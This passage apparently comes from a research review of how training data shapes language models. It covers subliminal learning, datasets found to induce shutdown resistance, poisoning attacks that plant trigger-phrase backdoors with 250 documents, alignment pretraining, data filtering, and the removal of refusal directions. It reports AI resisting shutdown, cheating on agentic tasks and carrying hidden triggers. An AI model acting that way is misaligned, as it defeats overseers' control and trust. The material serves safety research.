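the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. For losses, they divided by a instead.

They then tried to predict these changes from the models as they were before training. Comparing the written descriptions of two values hardly helped, with a rank correlation of 0.05 between predicted and actual effects. The best methods based on the models' internal vectors reached 0.45, and the highest attainable correlation was about 0.89. The vectors therefore contain information about side effects that the descriptions do not, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank.

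The three accounts can all be partly true. A character might be a direction among the model's vectors, which the model could have learned from features that occurred together in its corpus. The accounts differ in what a developer should inspect before training: what kind of author would write the examples, which surface features the examples share, or how training on them would move the model's vectors.

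### Traits passed on through numbers

Sometimes a reader would find no evidence of the trait in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

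They also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that reduces some error, such as its error at praising owls. If the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, the student's error at praising owls does not rise.

The main step in the argument is short when the student minimises squared error. Let t be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the outputs on the chosen inputs. The teacher's outputs have changed by about Jt. The student's step towards them is

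s = η Jᵀ J t,

where η is a small positive number. The product of the two weight changes is then

s · t = η (Jt) · (Jt) ≥ 0,

because no sum of squares is negative. The student's step thus never points away from the teacher's, and the teacher's step was the direction that reduced the error on owls.

A model with two weights, a and b, can illustrate this. Its owl score is a, the numbers it writes depend on a + b, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises a + b to 0.1. The student starts with the same weights and is trained only on the teacher's numbers. It could match them by changing either weight, but gradient training changes both equally, to 0.05. The student's owl score therefore rises half as much as the teacher's, without any training data about owls. If the student's numbers depended instead on b and a third weight, c, the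 same training would leave a at zero. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that traits usually did not pass between models with different starting weights.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. It covers one small step towards the teacher's full outputs, whereas the owl student took many steps on sampled and filtered text. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a change to its weights, but the owl teacher acquired its trait from an instruction.

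Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, show how fragile the effect is in models whose weights are public. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a matrix of weights W₀, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A,

where r, the rank, limits how complicated the addition can be, and α sets its strength. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but an adapter of rank 8 has only 64,000.

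Nief and colleagues trained each student model on 10,000 lists of numbers. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, a preference for cats passed on best with an adapter of rank 8, and a preference for eagles, owls or wolves with one of rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter. A preference for dolphins did not pass on at any rank, and the researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

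The result also depended on the system prompt, a short description of who the model is, given to it before a conversation begins. The table gives the highest share of answers mentioning a wolf across ranks from 2 to 256. The researchers reported that the share was 8.9 per cent before training.

| Prompt during training | Tested with "You are Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" |
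|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

In a further test, they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. This restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching the adapter on everywhere except that word removed the effect. The student had apparently learned to express its preference when a familiar word appeared in the prompt. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a trait that is very strong in actual use.

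The paper's title overstates its evidence. The experiments mainly concern favourite animals in open models. Cloud and colleagues had found their most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether rank matters there. The missing effect under full fine-tuning also does not contradict the theorem, which allows the effect to be too small to notice. Still, the findings make it unlikely that traits pass on reliably whenever one model learns from another's text.

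### Can anyone predict a side effect?

Researchers have had few examples to test their explanations on, because they built each one by hand or found it by accident. Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm, acting distressed and writing as if in the nineteenth century. For each, they looked for datasets that would teach the behaviour, read like ordinary training data, and not lead a reader to expect the effect.

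One of their methods imitates evolution. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another turns each description into about 150 questions and answers. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, on each dataset and test it for the behaviour. They keep the most successful descriptions, make small changes to them and repeat the process. Another method trains a model to rewrite real examples, and rewards it for examples that raise the probability of answers that show the behaviour. The remaining two methods adapt techniques from subliminal learning.

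A search like this may find datasets that only seem to work because the models judging them make mistakes. The researchers therefore had different, stronger models rate the 9,119 candidates afterwards, and kept the 6,575 whose trained models still showed the intended behaviour more often than the original model did. For 20 per cent of these, three versions of GPT-5.6 all failed to pick that behaviour from a list of eight. In one example, the training data was everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on them apologised repeatedly when criticised.

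Most of the effects also appeared in models other than the small one. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, 72 per cent of the datasets produced the behaviour in all five. Of the datasets that had fooled all three versions of GPT-5.6, 53 per cent did so. But some effects did not return when the researchers trained the same model on the same data again.

They then asked machine-learning researchers to read examples from 64 of the datasets and choose the behaviour that each dataset would cause. Twenty-one participants passed an attention check. Most datasets induced more than one behaviour, so the main score counts any induced behaviour as correct, and random guessing is right half the time.

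| Who chose | Any induced behaviour | The intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The left-hand column overstates how well both did. About 67 per cent of these datasets induced resistance to shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave this answer when it missed the intended behaviour. Its 57 per cent in the other column is more convincing, since a fixed answer would have been right for only one dataset in eight. But the participants chose from a list, whereas a developer reading a new dataset must first think of the behaviour that might change.

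These figures don't measure how common side effects are, because the researchers searched for datasets that cause them. The datasets were also small and synthetic, and the behaviours, though more frequent than before, often remained uncommon. The collection is useful for comparing methods of prediction, and it shows that data can't be assumed safe just because a reader notices nothing odd.

Developers can sometimes predict these effects without fine-tuning, by putting training examples into the original model's prompt. Graham and colleagues did this with five examples and then asked the model the test questions. The answers usually moved in the same direction as they did after fine-tuning, though less far, and on some subjects only fine-tuning moved them. The method also worked for another group's model, which had learned to claim consciousness. Examples in the prompt produced the related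 opinions in 27.4 per cent of cases and fine-tuning in 31.5 per cent, while telling the model to adopt the persona produced them in 82.3 per cent. With the insecure code, however, examples in the prompt did not reproduce the broad misbehaviour at all, so a developer relying on this method would have missed the best-known side effect of fine-tuning.

### How far a known trait will spread

Prediction is easier when a developer already knows which trait to look for. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They also trained models to flatter users when answering legal or medical questions. They call the spread of such a trait to new subjects persona generalisation.

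The rates inside and outside the training subject followed a simple law once the researchers had converted them to probit scores. A probit score says how far along a bell curve a percentage lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 per cent has a score of 0, and 84 per cent has a score of 1, because 84 per cent of a bell curve lies below one standard deviation above its middle. The law is

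score outside = α + β × score inside.

Each pair of subjects has its own intercept α and slope β. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, chosen here for illustration, the law gives these results:

| Unsafe answers inside the subject | Score inside | Score outside | Unsafe answers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

A developer who knew α and β from earlier models could measure a new model on medical questions and estimate its behaviour on home repairs. In 14 pairs of subjects, a single line for all five models accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation. Changing the learning rate, training length or adapter rank mostly moved a model along its line. These changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first place.

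The fit was weaker when Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the line from four models and used it to predict the fifth. The line then typically accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in flattery, but only 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe advice. From extreme sports to medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models. A new model can therefore fall far from a line that fitted earlier models well.

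The law also cannot guide a search for surprising datasets, because it applies only to examples that openly display the trait and needs earlier measurements for each pair of subjects. Researchers can use it to estimate how much unsafe advice will spread from medicine to cooking, but it would not have given them a reason to test a model trained on bird names for Victorian opinions.

### Limiting the spread

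Mukherjee and colleagues did find one setting that changed the slope. They trained only three neighbouring layers instead of the whole network. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. For the medicine-to-home-repairs pair, for example, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three.

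If the intercept were −0.5 in both cases and the model gave unsafe answers to 98 per cent of medical questions, these slopes would mean about 59 per cent unsafe answers on home repairs instead of 78. At 50 per cent on medical questions there would be no difference, and below that the lower slope would produce slightly more unsafe answers on home repairs. The researchers therefore claim a benefit only once a model has learned the target behaviour well, and even then a large part of the trait spreads.

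Flattery spread beyond the training subject equally easily whichever layers the researchers trained, with about as many flattering answers outside the subject as inside it. Choosing which layers to train may therefore work for one trait and fail for another. The researchers do not know why depth matters for unsafe advice, and they found no ready explanation in the geometry. When they added an "unsafe" direction to the vectors of an otherwise unchanged model, it had the most effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

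Diluting the data is a more familiar remedy. Graham and colleagues mixed their economics examples with an equal number of ordinary ones. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning model differed on only two. Leaving the data out altogether, as Anthropic did with the business skills, removes the cause but also loses whatever the data were meant to teach.

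Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction to the prompts, asking for the unwanted trait. The instruction is left out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Inoculation Prompting*. In a simple demonstration, they used training answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, the finished model wrote in capitals but mostly in English. They also used such instructions to reduce the broad misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code.

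The likely reason is that a model told to write bad code can do so by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves without the instruction. The security-class request in the original experiment may have worked the same way. But developers have to name the trait before training, and they could not have done so if they did not expect business lessons to affect honesty.

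The trait may also remain in the model, linked to the instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conditional Misalignment* that common remedies can hide misbehaviour, which then returns when a prompt resembles the training data. The preference for wolves in Nief and colleagues' work is a harmless example of a trait that depends on the prompt. It was nearly universal under one prompt and almost absent under another. Testing an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could therefore make the remedy look more complete than it is.

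## How far does the choice of training data decide what is learned?

Developers apply inoculation prompts and most other remedies for side effects after a model has learned most of what it knows. They can also act earlier, by choosing what goes into the corpus. They do this to raise the quality of the text, to keep certain knowledge out of the model, and to give the model better dispositions.

If a badly spelled forum post explains how to make a poison, a developer who wants good prose would discard it for its spelling, and one who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out would discard it for the recipe. A developer concerned with the model's dispositions might keep the thread if other users in it refuse to help. A selection method that works for one purpose may therefore fail for another.

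### Removing documents

Data filtering means removing chosen documents or tokens from a corpus before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep a model from learning specialist biology that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Their filter first passes any document containing fewer than two terms from a list. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then classifies the rest. Over 90 per cent of documents passed the first step, so the filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. In pretraining, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document flagged by the first, 8.4 per cent of the total.

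O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. On the standard multiple-choice test in this field, a model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

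The usual alternative is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a leading method called circuit breaking. If h(x) is the model's original vector for a text and h′(x) the new one, circuit breaking trains a small addition to the weights so that

harmless text: h′(x) ≈ h(x)

unwanted text: h′(x) · h(x) ≈ 0.

For example, a vector of (3, 4) could become (−4, 3), which has no component in the original direction. This is meant to prevent later layers from using the information.

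Circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well on ordinary questions, but filtering held up better when the researchers fine-tuned the models, as anyone can do once the weights are public. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the unwanted kind of text, more than ten times as much as the models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking. A likely reason is that methods applied after training mostly suppress knowledge, so a little further training restores it, while a filtered model has to learn the material for the first time.

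O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps a large number. Someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more with little extra effort. The researchers expect finding good training text to be harder.

### Removing single tokens

Filtering whole documents is wasteful. Suppose a travel article of 1,000 words includes 30 words on treating malaria. A developer who wants to remove medical knowledge must either keep those 30 words or lose the other 970.

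Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the 30. They tried to produce models that know biology but no medicine, since models small enough for them to train repeatedly cannot show truly dangerous skills. In the milder version of their method, the model still reads medical tokens but gets no correction for predicting them badly. The training error becomes

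error = −Σ m × log P(token | preceding tokens),

where m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The stricter version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

This requires a label for every token in the corpus. Rathi and Radford selected 600 features of a public sparse autoencoder whose descriptions concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one was active. This let them label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only its last word. Running the autoencoder on an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security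 depending on what comes before and after it.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The measure of missing medical skill was how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the normal amount after token removal and about 1/30 after document filtering. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

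The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. A judge model also rated their answers to common health questions correct far less often than those of unfiltered models, and at least ten times less often for the token-filtered models. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not change scores in other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million weights, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical performance.

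Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's vectors for unwanted text towards a random direction. They fine-tuned each of the largest models on medical text until it matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, but the one trained with medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, though the two groups used different unlearning methods and measured recovery differently.

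A model trained without data on a subject might fail to recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused health questions and ordinary requests at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In line with this, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

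### What a filter cannot do

The classifier makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford measured theirs with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and reached 0.89 on web text. If precision and recall were both 0.89, then 11 per cent of medical tokens would get through. In a corpus of one trillion tokens of which 5 per cent are medical, that leaves 5.5 billion. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

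A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly medical. This also removes more harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might also learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, although they saw no sign of this in models of up to 1.8 billion weights.

Even a perfect classifier would not solve the whole problem, because a model could work out some medicine from nonmedical text about chemistry and biology. The Othello model similarly learned a board that its training data never mentioned. The near-chance examination scores suggest that small models infer little this way. A larger model that reasons at length before answering might infer more, but neither group tested one.

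Users can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, though no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the abstract. How much this matters depends on where the abstract comes from. A person who can look it up could also read it without the model. A company that keeps its weights private could use the weakness by giving a database of sensitive material only to users it trusts.

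Teaching the filtered models false biology added no protection. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite existing specialist biology documents to include errors, then mixed them into the midtraining data. Training on this mix often raised the filtered models' test scores instead of lowering them. Slocum and colleagues had inserted false claims into models using synthetic documents that all supported one consistent story, whereas O'Brien and colleagues altered each document separately. They suspect that the resulting errors did not form a coherent belief.

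### Does low-quality text do harm?

Filtering for quality is much more common than filtering for knowledge, and it removes far more. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known training set, contains only about 1 per cent of the web text it started from. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether such filtering will always be worthwhile.

They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept half of the sample and the strictest kept 2 per cent. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data many times, and looked for the lowest error each version could reach with any amount of computation. They measured error on three cleaner collections of text, which if anything should have favoured the filtered data.

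The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computing power and the best with a lot. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version, but a model with 15 million weights showed no sign of ever doing better on it than on most of the filtered versions.

Even deliberately adding junk to the training data did little lasting harm. Strings of random letters hurt small models but did less damage to larger ones. When the researchers added web pages with the words in random order, models with 330 million weights eventually improved, even with twice as many scrambled pages as normal ones. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

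Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model to explain why size matters. Suppose that a corpus contains several separate patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and that the learner can tell from the input which pattern applies. If it has room for r patterns, its lowest possible error is

error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise.

Suppose two useful patterns have strengths 3 and 1, and a junk pattern has strength 2. A learner with room for two patterns learns the useful pattern of strength 3 and the junk pattern, but misses the useful pattern of strength 1. With room for three, it learns them all. Gu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the thresholds in learning facts.

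The conditions are demanding. The amount of training needed before unfiltered data won grew faster than the sample did. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at around 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less. Computing cost is roughly

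operations = 6 × weights × training tokens.

One of the two projections assumes 600 tokens per weight. At that ratio, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion weights on the whole archive about 42 times over. The projection also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times larger. For now, a developer with a limited budget still has good reason to filter for quality.

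Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn false claims that it reads often, such as that the capital of France is Copenhagen. But they argue that such text is fairly rare. In a brief check on four school and university subjects, documents that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. However, they used another model to judge the documents, and the archive ends before 2023, so it contains little text written by AI.

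Low error on web text is also a narrow goal. The raw archive would contain everything that O'Brien and colleagues removed, and a model that predicts the whole archive well has presumably learned the dangerous parts too. A developer could accept this paper's conclusion about spam and scrambled pages and still remove medical tokens.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Removing bad examples from training data has had mixed success in changing a model's dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful material, and found them no more consistently resistant to tampering than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a filter can catch knowledge such as a laboratory procedure because it is precise and comes from few documents. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. A model may even need to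 see bad behaviour before it can learn to avoid it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model picks up dispositions from text about AI. The web has many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model that learns to predict this text might learn to associate such behaviour with AI assistants, and then behave that way when it is told to be one.

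The researchers wrote over 4,000 questions that describe a situation and offer the model two actions. The bad action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding being shut down. For 2,671 of the questions, they had other models write synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. These included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, and many explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents in which the AI takes the good action and about 2,800 in which it takes the bad one. The other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, had no synthetic documents.

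They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on four versions of a corpus. The synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of the text in the last two versions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action.

| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
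| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the last model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, but a model that picked at random would choose it half the time, so this figure could reflect confusion as well as bad intentions.

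Identical fine-tuning reduced the differences between the models without removing them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Its average score on seven tests of general ability was about four points lower than the ordinary model's. Training on these documents did not protect models from the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues were able to do only one pretraining run for each corpus, so they can't say how much another random seed would have changed the results.

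### Why a second experiment found less

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same idea on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and a second copy on the same number about misbehaving AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

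On the two-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though they all did much better than Tice and colleagues' models and differed less from one another than those models did. On tests that imitate conversations, both copies trained on documents about AI did as well as or better than the third, but the kind of document mostly made no difference. On the agentic tests, where the model carries out a task and can cheat or secretly break rules, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

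| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | similar to o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when added late | 340 million tokens |
| Stage | throughout pretraining and midtraining, or late only | after pretraining |
| Later training | worked examples and pairs of better and worse answers, some about safety | worked examples and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
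| Tests | two-choice questions | two-choice questions, conversations, agentic tasks |

The training stage probably isn't the main reason. Tice and colleagues also tried adding their documents only at the very end, after midtraining, and this changed the models' choices more than spreading ten times as many throughout. After fine-tuning, the two methods gave similar results, with bad choices in 15.2 and 13.2 per cent of cases. They did not use reinforcement learning, so the effects of documents read early in pretraining might still last through it better than the effects of those read late, a possibility OpenAI mentions.

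The effect of scale is harder to judge because neither group varied the size of the model while keeping everything else the same. The amounts of late synthetic text were similar, but 340 million tokens may have less effect on a model that has learned more from the rest of its training. A more capable model also starts with better scores, which leaves less room for improvement.

OpenAI tested the copies at several points during reinforcement learning, which gives some evidence of its effect. Scores improved during this stage on all but one of the conversation tests, and outside the two-choice questions these changes were larger than the effect of the documents. But a difference remained on the two-choice questions at the end, so reinforcement learning had not erased everything the documents taught.

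The type of test is the best-supported explanation for the different results, since OpenAI gave all of its tests to the same three copies. Size, training stage and reinforcement learning were therefore the same for two-choice questions and coding tasks, yet the effect of the documents faded as the tests became less like the documents. It was already weaker on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues gave no agentic tests, because their models were not capable enough, so the two sets of results are compatible. The documents seem to change which action a model picks when it reads a description of a dilemma, but the only direct evidence so far suggests that they don't reliably change what it does in the middle of a task.

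Both studies also cast doubt on the idea that models simply imitate the AI described in their training data. After fine-tuning, the model that Tice and colleagues had trained on documents about misbehaving AI made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. In OpenAI's tests, the copy trained on such documents sometimes behaved better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that training on descriptions of these failures, in any form, may make them more noticeable to the model, so that it learns to avoid them faster in later training. It also warns that the documents might teach a model to recognise when it is being tested.

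### Shares and numbers

Developers usually describe a training mixture in percentages, such as 1 per cent documents about well-behaved AI, but the effect of some documents depends on their number, not their share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed this for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to give the model a hidden behaviour.

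Researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack's success.

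These behaviours were simple, and a more complicated one may need more than 250 documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such behaviours survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through, so they have not shown that 250 documents could compromise a finished product.

Still, the result is a problem for any developer who relies on proportions. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If a rule limits an untrusted source to 0.001 per cent of the corpus, it allows about 71 such documents in a corpus of 12 billion tokens, fewer than the 100 that failed. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 5.9 trillion tokens, it allows about 35,000. To give the same protection, the permitted share would have to shrink as the corpus grows. Similarly, a knowledge filter that catches 99.9 per cent of what it should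 will miss more documents in a larger corpus.

With the invented biographies, by contrast, a model could read each one thousands of times and learn almost nothing if they made up too small a share of the training data. One possible reason is that the biographies contained a huge number of separate facts that competed for the model's capacity, while all 250 planted documents taught the same simple rule. Clean text also never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to correct the rule. A source's percentage of the training data may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much a model will learn from a large and varied source, but a poor guide to whether it will learn one simple rule from a few hundred documents.

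## What can be guaranteed about learned representations?

Choosing training data carefully makes a model more likely to learn what its developers intend, but they still have to check what it learned. One way is to look inside the model, but work from 2025 and 2026 shows that many different explanations of the same network can pass a single check. Researchers therefore disagree about whether anyone can guarantee what a representation means and what evidence a guarantee would need.

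### What a successful probe shows

Suppose a hospital's language model reads case notes and warns doctors before they prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient. A researcher trains a probe that identifies smokers from the model's vectors with 95 per cent accuracy. The vectors therefore contain information about smoking, but that information may never affect the model's warnings.

The probe may also have done much of the work itself. A powerful probe can memorise which words go with which label, so its accuracy partly reflects its own training. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, for instance by tossing a coin, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The coin tosses have no meaning that the model could have learned, so the probe has to memorise them. The useful figure is

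selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a large probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points. A smaller probe that scores 93 and 60 per cent has a selectivity of 33 points, so it gives better evidence that the representation encodes the property, although it is slightly less accurate on the real task.

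*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers tried several such remedies but never settled how powerful a probe should be. The answer depends on how networks encode information, which is what the probe was meant to reveal. Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe extracts.

### Removing parts and copying them

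To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the model's internal activity and watch its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component carries the relevant information.

To test whether components are sufficient to produce a behavior, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the model on two inputs and copy the components' activity from one run into the other. If they copy the activity of a few components from the run on an allergic patient's note into the run on another patient's note, and the model then produces a warning, those components carry information that the model uses.

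In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened on five chat models that normally refused 65 to 91 per cent of 572 harmful requests. With one direction removed from their internal vectors, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests. A probe could have found a direction correlated with harmful requests, but it could not have shown that changing the direction affects refusal.

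Interventions can still mislead when a model has a backup component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a small example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Removing either component alone changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who removed one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

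Keeping only A also gives the right output, as does keeping only B, so two explanations fit every normal run. They are the same size, so preferring the smaller one does not help. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, while an explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the one with both components. A researcher who cannot make these changes should report that either pathway is enough.

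*Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state such assumptions when they make causal claims. Anyone who copies activity between runs assumes that the chosen components cover every causal path, that the copying does not activate a normally dormant path, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many explanations would pass the field's usual tests if researchers could try them all. The researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A person could compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list every circuit (a part of the network that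 connects inputs to output).

They ran each circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then found an average of 536 ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 altogether. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

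Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so passing the test on all of them is a weak requirement. A language model must handle far more varied inputs, which should rule out more explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that several groups of neurons in real models could each be sufficient for the same behaviour, but this was less common when the model was confident of its answer.

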